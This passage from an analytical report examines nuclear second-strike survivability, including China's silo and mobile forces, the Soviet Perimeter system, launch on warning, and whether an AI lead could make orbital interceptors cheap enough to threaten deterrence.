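- For silos, the result depends on how accurate American submarine warheads are and how much pressure a silo can withstand, with figures from earlier technical studies. No silo missiles should survive in 2025. In 2035, if China has filled its new fields with missiles that already carry warheads, no more than two or three should.
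- Mobile launchers sit in known garrisons in peacetime, and very few survive. On high alert they drive to underground sites, and American sensors get several chances to detect them along the way. In the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.
- CSIS judges that the submarines probably wouldn't survive either, or would have to stay in protected waters from which they couldn't reach most of the United States. The bombers lack the range to matter.

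The silo estimate depends heavily on the reliability of American warheads. If two warheads attack each of 350 silos, CSIS's figure of two or three surviving missiles implies that each warhead has about a 92 percent chance of success. Lieber and Press assume that ballistic missiles miss or fail 20 to 30 percent of the time. At 20 percent, 14 Chinese missiles would survive, and at 30 percent more than 30 would, several times CSIS's figure. The estimate's scope is also somewhat unclear, because CSIS's text describes fully loaded silo fields, but a note to its chart assumes that only half of the missiles would have their warheads attached in peacetime.

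The estimate for mobile launchers depends on how likely the United States is to find a launcher at each stage. CSIS took these probabilities from Wu's 2020 study, whose most recent case was 2010, and nobody outside government can check them against real American performance. Suppose China has 136 launchers, the United States gets three separate opportunities to find each one, and it destroys every launcher it finds. If the probability of detection is 45 percent each time, about 23 launchers would survive; at 30 percent, about 47 would. The United States could therefore destroy most of the launchers even with modest detection probabilities, but modest errors in those probabilities make a large difference to how many survive.

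CSIS's figure also implies a high rate of success by historical standards. If 22 of 136 launchers survived, the United States would have destroyed 84 percent of them, and CSIS expects China to have more than 136 by the 2030s. American planners in the Cold War hoped to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force, and Israel claims to have destroyed a third of Iran's launchers in 2025 after years of preparation. CSIS's estimate depends on several conditions, including continued improvement in American surveillance, and is best read as an outcome that a cautious Chinese planner might fear.

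Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in the mobile force. They think even a large nuclear power couldn't prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China's launchers can hide in tunnels spread across vast mountainous areas. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Underground Great Wall and Nuclear Deterrence* puts the length of the tunnel network at 3,017 miles. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reports that Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, also claims that the tunnels and China's forces at sea together give it a credible second strike. A former officer has a reason to say so in public, since the claim itself helps to deter. CSIS argues that the United States can use conventional weapons to block access to deep sites. But its own estimate of up to 22 surviving launchers is compatible with what Kristensen and colleagues say, so they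 disagree mainly about whether a few surviving missiles are enough.

Even a few surviving warheads might do enormous damage. Those in CSIS's estimate have a yield of 425 kilotons each, roughly 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If 30 of them flew towards the United States and met its 44 existing interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, about ten would get through on average, not counting any interceptors lost to decoys. But CSIS notes that 30 warheads is within the range of "limited" attacks that supporters of a better missile defence want to stop. China objects so strongly to Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump wants to build, because a shield that couldn't stop China's full force might still look useful against the warheads that survived an attack.

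China has gained most by increasing the number of warheads an attacker would need. Aiming two warheads at each silo would have taken 36 warheads before the buildup, when China had 18 silos, and would take 736 against the full 368. If the United States held half of its roughly 1,370 ballistic-missile warheads in reserve against Russia, as CSIS assumes, it would have about 685 left, too few to aim two at every silo even if none went to the mobile launchers. The United States could load more warheads from storage, but only with advance preparation. It could also use conventional missiles and aircraft against other targets, but CSIS points out that a war might already have used up many of those missiles, and that American aircraft might not control the sky long enough to hunt for launchers.

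The buildup has improved China's position, but China still lacks the second-strike capability that the United States and Russia have. CSIS concludes that China has not substantially increased its ability to retaliate relative to the size of its investment. That is fair if China wanted to guarantee large-scale retaliation. China has done better by Wu's lower standard, because an American president would now have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions to attack China's arsenal, leave fewer weapons to deter Russia, and still expect to lose cities.

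### Early-warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes that China is building a version of launch on warning called early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon's December 2025 report was the first to give detection and alert times for the Chinese system. Korda explains that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

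If sending the order takes two minutes and launching takes three, as in the earlier timetable, Chinese leaders would have about 21 minutes to assess and decide when attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine missile fired from 3,500 kilometres away would arrive after about 14 minutes and leave them five. Placing the silos deep inside China therefore gives leaders some extra time and keeps the silos out of range of cruise missiles.

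China's warning system is still small. The Pentagon thinks China probably had five warning satellites in early 2025, while CSIS counts three. Korda notes that the system would resemble the American and Russian ones if it required both satellites and large ground-based radars to confirm an attack. This requirement would also make a single faulty sensor less likely to start a war, provided that the satellites and radars don't share software that causes the same mistake in both.

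According to the Pentagon, China launched several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession from a training centre into western China in December 2024. A state would need this ability to fire its silo-based missiles before an incoming attack hit them. But the launches could equally have been practice for retaliation after an attack, and nothing in Korda's account indicates that a simulated warning triggered them.

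An exercise in November 2021 is more suggestive. The umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to leave, but the commander ordered his troops to stay and fire before the enemy missile arrived. Chinese reports didn't specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. The Pentagon says the Rocket Force still holds exercises that include early warning of a nuclear strike and a launch in response.

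Kristensen and colleagues are cautious about reading these developments as a formal change of policy. China has long planned to arm its missiles in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them. It still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Early-warning counterstrike is arguably consistent with that promise, since the other side would have launched first, but a counterstrike triggered by a false alarm would break it by accident.

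Storing the warheads separately is a strong safeguard against such an accident, because a missile without a warhead can't start a nuclear war. It also means that most of the force can't currently carry out an early-warning counterstrike in peacetime. China's leaders would have to raise the alert level first, and according to China's official description, only the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can order that. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would hand over warheads in normal times after removing so many of his missile officers.

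That could change as China fills its silos. Suppose 100 silo missiles carried warheads at all times and each had a 30 percent chance of launching before an attack arrived. On average 30 would escape, more than CSIS estimates the entire mobile force would deliver in the 2030s. China's generals could reasonably see keeping silo missiles armed and ready to launch as the cheapest improvement available. The Pentagon expects China to keep many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030.

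China has therefore only partly chosen countermeasures over speed. Its mobile launchers, tunnels and submarines can help it wait out an attack. The 320 new silos, its most visible investment, force an attacker to use more warheads whether or not China launches early, but China would save many of the missiles in them only by launching early. A more survivable mobile force could still reduce the pressure to do so. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal might make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it and so less likely to overreact.

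### What is known about Chinese AI in warning and command

There is little public evidence that China uses AI in its nuclear forces. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, drawing on Buckley's review, reports that the Rocket Force is studying how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past enemy defences. Such software would guide a weapon after people had decided to fire it. If it worked, it would make a small number of surviving missiles more valuable, and China would have less reason to launch quickly.

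In 2026 researchers at two Chinese military institutes also warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the New York Times that these risks are a major consideration for China. In July Xi held a meeting on the military uses of AI, which shows that the leadership is paying attention to the subject but is little evidence about nuclear command.

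Korda's and Kristensen's accounts of China's warning network describe satellites, radars and command centres but don't mention AI. China probably uses some, because machine learning is well suited to sorting infrared and radar signals, the United States is already developing such software, and five minutes leaves little time to check an alarm by hand. This is an inference from the incentives. No public source shows that Chinese software recommends a nuclear launch or can order one.

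China's official statements point the other way. China reached an agreement with the Biden administration on human control in 2024, and its April 2026 report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty describes a highly centralised command that launches only on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Neither document covers the software that assesses a warning, and the two governments have held no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions since the agreement. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

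## Whether threatened states have chosen countermeasures, automation or both

Since 2020 China has worked both to protect its missiles and to be able to launch them sooner. It has dug silos, sent more submarines on patrol and shortened its warning time. Other threatened states have longer records. Countermeasures reduce the danger of accidental war, as well as saving missiles, if protecting weapons makes a government less eager to automate. But if frightened governments adopt both, adding missile trucks and submarines will not stop them from automating launch decisions.

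### What confidence in a second strike should change

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes that states more confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. An earlier version by Horowitz and colleagues covered every kind of automation. The reasoning is that missing an attack is much less harmful to a state that can still retaliate afterwards. A state that would lose all its missiles in an attack has reason to make its warning software very sensitive, despite more false alarms, and to act on an alarm quickly.

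If countermeasures replace automation, a state should delegate less to machines after it has made its weapons safer. Alternatively, a threatened state may do both, because each measure guards against a different failure. On either view, states that feel threatened would automate more than those that don't, so comparing the two groups can't show which view is right. The better test is whether a state delegates less once it has protected its weapons.

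Horowitz qualifies the claim with "all else being equal" and expects evidence to emerge in the coming years. He also thinks insecure states will be less willing to sign agreements on human control. UN votes don't fit that pattern neatly. The United States, Britain and France all have submarines on patrol, yet they opposed the 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems, perhaps because of its broad wording.

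### The Soviet Union did both

The late Soviet Union is the most useful case because it was afraid, it had the money to respond, and its officers later talked about it. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected their testimony for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that almost all the Soviet officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They felt insecure even when the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles.

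Soviet leaders first tried to make retaliation possible. In the late 1960s, they told the armed forces and the arms industry to strengthen missile silos and improve the warning and command systems. The Soviet Union later put missiles on trucks and trains and kept submarines in protected home waters. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for the General Staff's leadership, told Hines and colleagues that the truck-mounted SS-20, which threatened targets in Europe and Asia, was very hard to destroy.

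The Soviet Union also prepared to fire faster. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the main aim was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Satellites would report a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the newer missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left the leaders more than 12 minutes to decide after the radar confirmation, before subtracting the time needed to brief them and for the missiles to get clear. The previous generation of missiles had needed 20 minutes to get ready and couldn't have launched in time.

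The Soviet Union built survivable weapons and adopted launch on warning over roughly the same years. It also developed Perimeter, which Russians called the "dead hand".

### How Perimeter probably worked

The most detailed account comes from Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. As Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes it, Perimeter worked in five steps:

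1. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a special radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Until then the station could not order a launch.
2. Instruments at the station would watch for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occurred, the equipment would put together a launch order, with a small team on hand to carry out some mechanical procedures.
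4. A buried antenna would send the order to rockets up to 600 miles away, in silos or on trucks. These rockets carried radio transmitters and would launch themselves.
5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets would broadcast the order over the missile fields. The missiles would then fire without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence observed part of this on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket took off from a test site in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later its signal launched a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The exercise is good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the trigger, because the General Staff had switched the system on at the start and nothing in Blair's account indicates that sensors gave the signal.

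In every account of a working system, people kept control of the first step. When Korobushin was asked whether an earthquake could set off the dead hand, he replied that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only during a crisis. His answer is reassuring about ordinary times, but a false signal would also be most dangerous during a crisis. RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication from the dead hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia.

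### What the witnesses dispute

Accounts differ over whether people also controlled the last step. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Perimeter would wait about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt, then pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, who would decide whether to launch the rockets. The small team in Blair's account seems to have had less say, and Korobushin told his interviewer that nobody needed to push a button.

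Other insiders deny that the Soviet Union ever deployed an automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said the country had explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted their development. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with sensors for light, radiation and ground shaking, and that two senior officials had approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the officer who later told American researchers that the trigger existed.

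These accounts partly fit together if the Soviet Union had two versions in mind. Burr and Savranskaya distinguish command rockets that people would launch by hand from a proposed system that would launch them automatically. The manual version almost certainly existed, given the 1984 flight and the number of witnesses who describe it, but it is doubtful that the automatic one did. Most likely, machines detected the explosions and transmitted the order, while a few officers who had lost contact with Moscow made the final decision. In this report's terms, that is predelegation supported by extensive automation. If Korobushin's description was right, though, the system was full delegation.

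### Why build it in secret?

The Soviet Union never told the Americans about Perimeter, even though a dead hand can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Former Soviet officers told Horowitz and colleagues' sources that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an unclear warning may fear that waiting means losing the chance to retaliate. A leader who can switch on Perimeter can wait for proof, because someone or something will retaliate even if the warning is real and the first warhead destroys the Kremlin.

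On this plausible account, Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous because automating one part of the response reduced the pressure to launch on warning. But like any system that waits for explosions, Perimeter could fire only the missiles that survived, so this benefit depended on also having mobile missiles or very strong silos.

There is also little evidence that Perimeter changed Soviet plans. Korobushin described launch on warning as the purpose of the whole control system, and in 1993 Blair wrote that Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch. Perimeter may have calmed a leader in the worst few minutes of a crisis, but the armed forces kept the faster option of launching on warning.

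### Threats to weapons and threats to leaders

The Soviet Union faced a threat to its missiles and a threat of "decapitation", an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces. The two threats called for different answers. A writer whose book covers the dead hand told Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee defence official, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings couldn't reach most Soviet missiles and could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow.

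Launch on warning didn't work well against this second threat either. A missile covers 1,800 kilometres, roughly the Pershing II's range, in about ten minutes by the formula given earlier. The whole flight would have been shorter than the 14 minutes Korobushin's timetable allowed after radar confirmation.

The chance that a state can retaliate is approximately

$$R = w \times c$$

where *w* is the chance that enough weapons survive and *c* is the chance that somebody can still order them to fire. Suppose *w* is 50 percent and *c* is 40 percent, so the state can retaliate only 20 percent of the time. Mobile missiles that raise *w* to 90 percent bring the total to 36 percent. If the state then raises *c* to 90 percent as well, the total reaches 81 percent.

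In this example, protecting the command helps more when the weapons are also protected. Raising *c* from 40 to 90 percent adds 25 percentage points to the chance of retaliation if enough weapons survive only half the time, but 45 points once the state has its mobile missiles. Decoys, silos and trucks can therefore weaken the case for launch on warning but strengthen the case for a dead hand, because enough weapons are then likely to survive to be fired after the leaders die.

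The Soviet Union built both mobile missiles and Perimeter, which is consistent with Horowitz's hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a state's confidence in its whole second strike, and Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders had doubted all of theirs, including the communications and the launch systems. But the Soviet case counts against the simpler idea that enough mobile launchers and silos will make automation unattractive.

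### Keeping command alive without automating the decision

A state can raise *c* without letting a machine decide, most obviously by putting leaders and transmitters underground. In the early 1990s, Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, with strengthened antennas that could send submerged submarines the order to retaliate. Korobushin said the silos for the command rockets could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary missile silos. The extra strength made sense because a few rockets carried the order for every missile. An attacker could still aim several accurate warheads at each of these silos.

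Aircraft are harder to target because they move. The United States had flying command posts that could send launch orders, and Korobushin said the Soviet Union responded in 1977 by developing a similar but better system. Command rockets also count as a countermeasure if a person launches them. They transmit orders as a radio mast would, but the attacker can't destroy them in advance.

A state can also add places from which its leader can command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of Russia's forces, describes how in a crisis the supreme commander would move to the central command post or a reserve one, and the control system would switch from peacetime to combat mode. These measures take time, so they help more in a slow crisis than in a surprise attack.

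Redundancy makes the biggest difference. Suppose each route for a launch order has a 40 percent chance of surviving, counting both the transmitter and a person entitled to use it. If the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

$$c = 1 - 0.6^n$$

where *n* is the number of routes. Three routes give 78 percent and four give 87 percent, almost as good as the 90 percent in the example above. The routes must really be separate, though. Four transmitters that use the same flawed codes may all fail together, as the Soviet launch network apparently could have before someone fixed it.

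AI could help keep communications working without controlling a launch. Horowitz and colleagues suggest using long-endurance uncrewed aircraft to replace lost communication satellites, and networks that automatically reroute messages when an enemy jams or bombs them. Better communications would also make a dead hand less likely to register a broken cable as the destruction of the government.

Another option is predelegation, which gives more people advance authority to launch nuclear weapons. In 1993 Blair wrote that American commanders had held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Nearly the same conditions would have triggered Perimeter, which relied on sensors instead of officers to detect them. Predelegation keeps human judgment in the decision,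 but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Russia, North Korea and the United States

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that would carry a large nuclear warhead across an ocean. When President Putin presented it with other new weapons in March 2018, he linked them to America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Poseidon thus responds to a threat that comes after launch, when interceptors might stop the missiles that survived a first strike. A torpedo avoids those interceptors, though extra warheads and decoys would probably get past them more cheaply.

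In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test in which a submarine launched Poseidon and its reactor started. The test doesn't show that Russia has deployed the weapon. According to Horowitz, Poseidon could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, which would make it hard to supervise or recall. But if a submarine launches it on a president's order, a person still decides to attack, and the automation only steers the weapon.

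Russia's Poseidon fits the hypothesis poorly, because Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals and so should be among the states with the least need for risky automation. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers to conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation could be right, but if analysts infer a state's insecurity from the risks it takes, no case can prove the hypothesis wrong.

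North Korea is a better example of a threatened state. It has few weapons, a small road network and a rival, South Korea, that has openly planned since 2016 to strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. It keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers. In September 2022 it also passed a law under which, if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance.

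The word "automatically" in the law could mean that a machine is involved, but it is just as consistent with sealed orders telling officers to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang. The law may also be partly a bluff, since a state that fears decapitation benefits if its enemies believe that killing its leader won't prevent a launch.

The same law leaves nuclear decisions to Kim Jong Un, who trusts few of his officers and so has reason not to delegate launch authority to them in advance. That distrust gives him a separate reason to automate, because with an automated system he could keep sole control while he lives and still threaten retaliation after his death. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built such a system, and its ability to build a reliable sensor network is doubtful.

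The United States seems at first to fit the hypothesis. It has secure submarines and a policy of human control, and its officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in the central parts of nuclear command. In 2016, while Russian sources were speculating about uncrewed nuclear bombers, the American general in charge of bombers and land-based missiles said he wanted a crew in the new B-21.

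But the United States predelegated launch authority for decades despite having safe submarines. Submarines protect missiles but not a president in Washington. The American record suggests that a state with secure weapons may still loosen control over launches if it fears for its leaders. The United States gave that control to officers, perhaps because it was confident in its arsenal or because a democracy with professional armed forces finds officers easier to trust.

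| Case | Threat | Countermeasures | Changes in launch authority | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | Strikes on silos and on leaders in Moscow | Stronger silos, mobile missiles, protected submarines, command rockets | Launch on warning; duty officers could probably take over after an attack | High for sending the order, disputed for the trigger |
| Russia, Poseidon | Missile defence | A weapon that avoids interceptors | None known | High for steering the weapon; launch decision apparently human |
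| North Korea, since 2022 | Strikes on launchers and leaders | Mobile launchers | Planned retaliation if the command is in danger | Unknown |
| United States | Strikes on silos, bombers and Washington | Submarines, airborne command posts | Predelegation from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s | High for sending the order; launch decision human |

### How far four cases can take the argument

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so even a perfect match between insecurity and automation would prove little. If two of four states felt insecure and two automated their launch decisions at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that the insecure states were the two that automated. The real cases are less clear than that, because nobody knows for certain whether North Korea or the Soviet Union delegated the decision at all.

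The Soviet evidence is unusually good because the state collapsed and its officers then talked to researchers. Existing governments may have similar systems unknown to outsiders. Even the Soviet witnesses disagree on basic points. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff had not thought war was imminent in the early 1980s, while Batenin couldn't remember a more tense period since the Cuban missile crisis.

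Some Soviet weapons that look like countermeasures may have been built to keep arms factories working rather than to answer a threat. Burr and Savranskaya report that the arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and that officials resisted cuts because of the unemployment they would cause.

The technology has also changed since Perimeter, which followed fixed rules. If it detected explosions and lost contact with Moscow, it moved to the next step. Horowitz and colleagues explain that such systems can be reliable in predictable conditions but often fail in new ones. Machine learning, unlike Perimeter, could judge from thousands of weak signals that an attack is coming. That might tempt a government to automate earlier in the process, before any bomb has exploded. But machine learning is also harder to predict, which is a reason not to use it this way.

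Taken together, the cases favour the view that threatened states choose both countermeasures and automation. They also partly support Horowitz, since the most frightened governments have gone furthest towards automatic retaliation. No case clearly shows a state giving up automation because it had bought safer weapons.

### Pressure from conventional war

A state with a perfect second strike may still want to automate its conventional forces. Tanks, aircraft and air defences, unlike a nuclear arsenal, have to win battles, and the side that reacts more slowly may lose.

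If 20 missiles arrive over two minutes and one officer needs 30 seconds to approve each interception, that officer can deal with four of them. Five officers could deal with all 20, so people and procedures can sometimes substitute for automation here too. But if the attacker sends 200 cheap drones in the same two minutes, the defender needs 50 officers, and software that fires by itself becomes very attractive.

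Keeping the officer doesn't guarantee human control either. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot air defence system had the final say over firing but shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", Horowitz and colleagues report.

Safe nuclear arsenals may even add to this pressure. Under the "stability-instability paradox", when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight below that level. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, see signs of this in Ukraine. Russia's nuclear threats led the Biden administration to limit the advanced weapons it supplied, and Ukraine responded by developing its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. Nuclear deterrence partly worked, and the competition moved to newer conventional technology. They note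 that such technology has not led to nuclear escalation so far, but think it is too early to draw a firm lesson.

Automated conventional war could still put pressure on nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose quickly may rely more on its nuclear weapons, though Horowitz points out that war plans already allow for conventional defeat. The more immediate problem is that some states use the same radars, satellites and command networks for both kinds of forces. Software that selects a radar as a conventional target could unintentionally blind a nuclear warning system. Separate networks would reduce that risk, as would requiring a person to approve any attack on a site that may serve both.

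## Whether an AI lead can make countermeasures unaffordable

Extra launchers, decoys and submarine patrols reduce the pressure on a nuclear state only while it can afford them. A state that hides its missiles can often spend less than a rival trying to destroy them. A large AI lead might reverse that by making satellites and interceptors cheap for the leading state only.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes this argument, condensing the longer Substack essay in which Pimpale also examined submarine detection. Call the state ahead in AI the leader and the nuclear state it threatens the follower. The argument then has four steps:

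1. AI does most of the design, analysis and paperwork in military research and production.
2. The leader's satellites and interceptors become about ten times cheaper.
3. The follower has no comparable AI and still pays the old prices for its missiles.
4. Each new missile therefore costs the follower more to build than it costs the leader to cancel.

Pimpale illustrates the last step with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. Buying interceptors makes no sense at those prices, but it does if AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, but the article predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold. A tenfold cut would leave the interceptor at $1 million, the same as the missile, and the leader would need more than one per missile because some would miss.

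### How much cheaper AI could make the hardware

The case for large savings depends on how much aerospace companies spend on office work. Pimpale examined the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly, two American launch companies. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, legal work and sales. AI could in principle do most of the work in both categories. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching rockets, which includes engineering and bought-in parts as well as welding and assembly.

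If AI did all the research and administration for free and changed nothing else, these companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 percent of the cost of building and launching. AI may be able to remove some of that cost, because parts suppliers also employ engineers and lawyers. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But much of that gap exists because suppliers spread the cost of development and testing over few sales. A government could close much of the gap without AI by ordering 100,000 star trackers, and its rival could do the same.

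An American ground-based interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could build one for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and expects about $3 million with it. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. Digging is harder to automate, and AI-assisted research wouldn't reduce the silo's cost much. The leader could put several interceptors in one silo, or put them in orbit, where they need no silo.

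### What interceptors in orbit would cost

A missile is easiest to hit in its boost phase, the first few minutes after launch, when its engine is burning and it hasn't yet released any warheads or decoys. An interceptor has to be nearby at that moment, usually over enemy territory or a distant ocean. Brilliant Pebbles, an American project of the late 1980s, would have put 10,000 small interceptors in orbit for this purpose. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given silo field to help.

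Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten fired in quick succession from one place would take 100,000. Each would weigh about a tonne, so launching all 100,000 at $100 a kilogram would cost $10 billion. Building them at a guessed $100,000 each would cost another $10 billion. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could easily afford the $20 billion total.

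Both prices are optimistic. Fetter and Sankaran estimate $500 a kilogram for SpaceX's Starship rocket, assuming that reusing it lowers the cost of a launch to $50 million. At that price, launching the interceptors would cost $50 billion, and the whole constellation would cost $60 billion.

The price of the interceptors is even less certain. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate of the production cost of Brilliant Pebbles, roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. That estimate already excludes research, so a fall to $100,000 would have to come largely from cheaper manufacturing. SpaceX spends about $250,000 on a 260-kilogram Starlink satellite, which, unlike an interceptor, doesn't have to hit an accelerating rocket.

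The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates a far higher cost. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts a shield like Golden Dome at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about 60 percent of it for interceptors in orbit. The 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Payload, a space-industry news site, reports that CBO assumed an average of $22 million per satellite, launch costs of $500 a kilogram and a new constellation every five years.

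CBO uses the same launch price as Fetter and Sankaran, so cheaper rockets explain little of the gap between $20 billion and roughly $700 billion. CBO assumes 780 interceptors per missile, compared with Pimpale's 10,000, but each costs 220 times as much. CBO also includes four generations of satellites over 20 years. If Pimpale's interceptors lasted only five years, the $20 billion would become $80 billion over the same period. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that when CBO updated its older estimates for cheaper launch, they fell by only 30 to 40 percent.

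CBO had to estimate the cost of a notional design because the Pentagon hasn't published its own. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside estimators simply multiply the cost of old systems. His criticism is fair for estimates based on past prices, because they can't be used to test a claim that AI will change those prices. But Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that he also told Congress in April 2026 that high costs might keep orbital interceptors out of the final design.

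The table compares the cost of one generation of interceptors under different assumptions. The last column assumes that the leader's first strike destroys 98 to 99 percent of the follower's missiles, so the leader has to intercept only one or two of every 100 the follower builds.

| Assumptions | Interceptors per missile | Cost of each interceptor in orbit | Cost per missile intercepted | Expected cost per missile the follower builds |
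|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | 10,000 | $0.2 million | $2 billion | $20–40 million |
| Pimpale, with launch at $500 a kilogram | 10,000 | $0.6 million | $6 billion | $60–120 million |
| Interceptor at the price of a Starlink satellite, launch at $500 | 10,000 | $0.75 million | $7.5 billion | $75–150 million |
| CBO, not counting launch | 780 | $22 million | $17 billion | $170–340 million |

### Can the follower build missiles for less?

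At Pimpale's prices, which assume launch at $100 a kilogram, the follower would have to add each missile for less than $20 million to $40 million to stay ahead, which may be difficult. If its silo cost $21 million, like an American interceptor silo, it would have at most $19 million left for the missile and warhead. If launch cost $500 a kilogram, it would have $39 million to $99 million left. Neither Sentinel's average price nor anything China publishes shows what one more missile would cost. So Pimpale's conclusion is plausible at $100 a kilogram but doubtful at $500.

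The leader would also have to pay for the first strike. Two new Sentinel warheads per silo would add $74 million to the leader's costs for each missile the follower builds, unless the leader has spare warheads in storage.

Preparing only for the average number of survivors would also be reckless. If the follower has 100 missiles and each has a 2 percent chance of surviving, two survive on average, but there is a 32 percent chance that more than two do. To be 99 percent sure of having enough interceptors, the leader would have to prepare for six survivors. That triples the cost per missile built, from $40 million to $120 million, even if every interceptor works.

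Submarines are a bigger problem for the leader because all the missiles on one are either destroyed or survive together. Pimpale estimates that a submarine can fire about one missile a minute. Stopping all 12 missiles from a Chinese Type 094 would take 120,000 interceptors, which would cost $24 billion at Pimpale's prices or $72 billion with launch at $500. Even the lower figure is more than twice the price of a Columbia-class submarine. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of sinking the submarine first, the expected cost would fall to $2.4 billion, but that would buy only a tenth of the interceptors needed if the submarine survived and fired all its missiles.

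A second submarine in another ocean might add little to the cost of the defense, because the same constellation covers both oceans. The follower would do better to fire many missiles from one area. Pimpale notes that it could group its submarines, though that would make them easier to find. Pimpale considers mobile launchers less of a threat because each can fire only one missile at a time. But several hidden in the same region could fire together if their communications survived.

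### Faster rockets and cheap warhead decoys

The follower can also shorten the boost phase with a faster-burning engine, as the Soviet Union did when it faced the prospect of American missile defences in space. As a rough rule, the number of interceptors needed for each missile is

$$N \propto \frac{1}{(b-d)^2}$$

where *b* is how long the missile's engine burns and *d* is the delay before an interceptor sets off. The square appears because an interceptor with twice as much time can cover four times the area.

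Suppose the engine burns for 180 seconds and the leader takes 60 seconds to detect the launch and order an interception, leaving 120 seconds to reach the missile. A new engine that burns for 120 seconds would leave 60, so the leader would need four times as many interceptors, and Pimpale's figure of $2 billion per missile would rise to $8 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and many times that for a missile with a faster boost.

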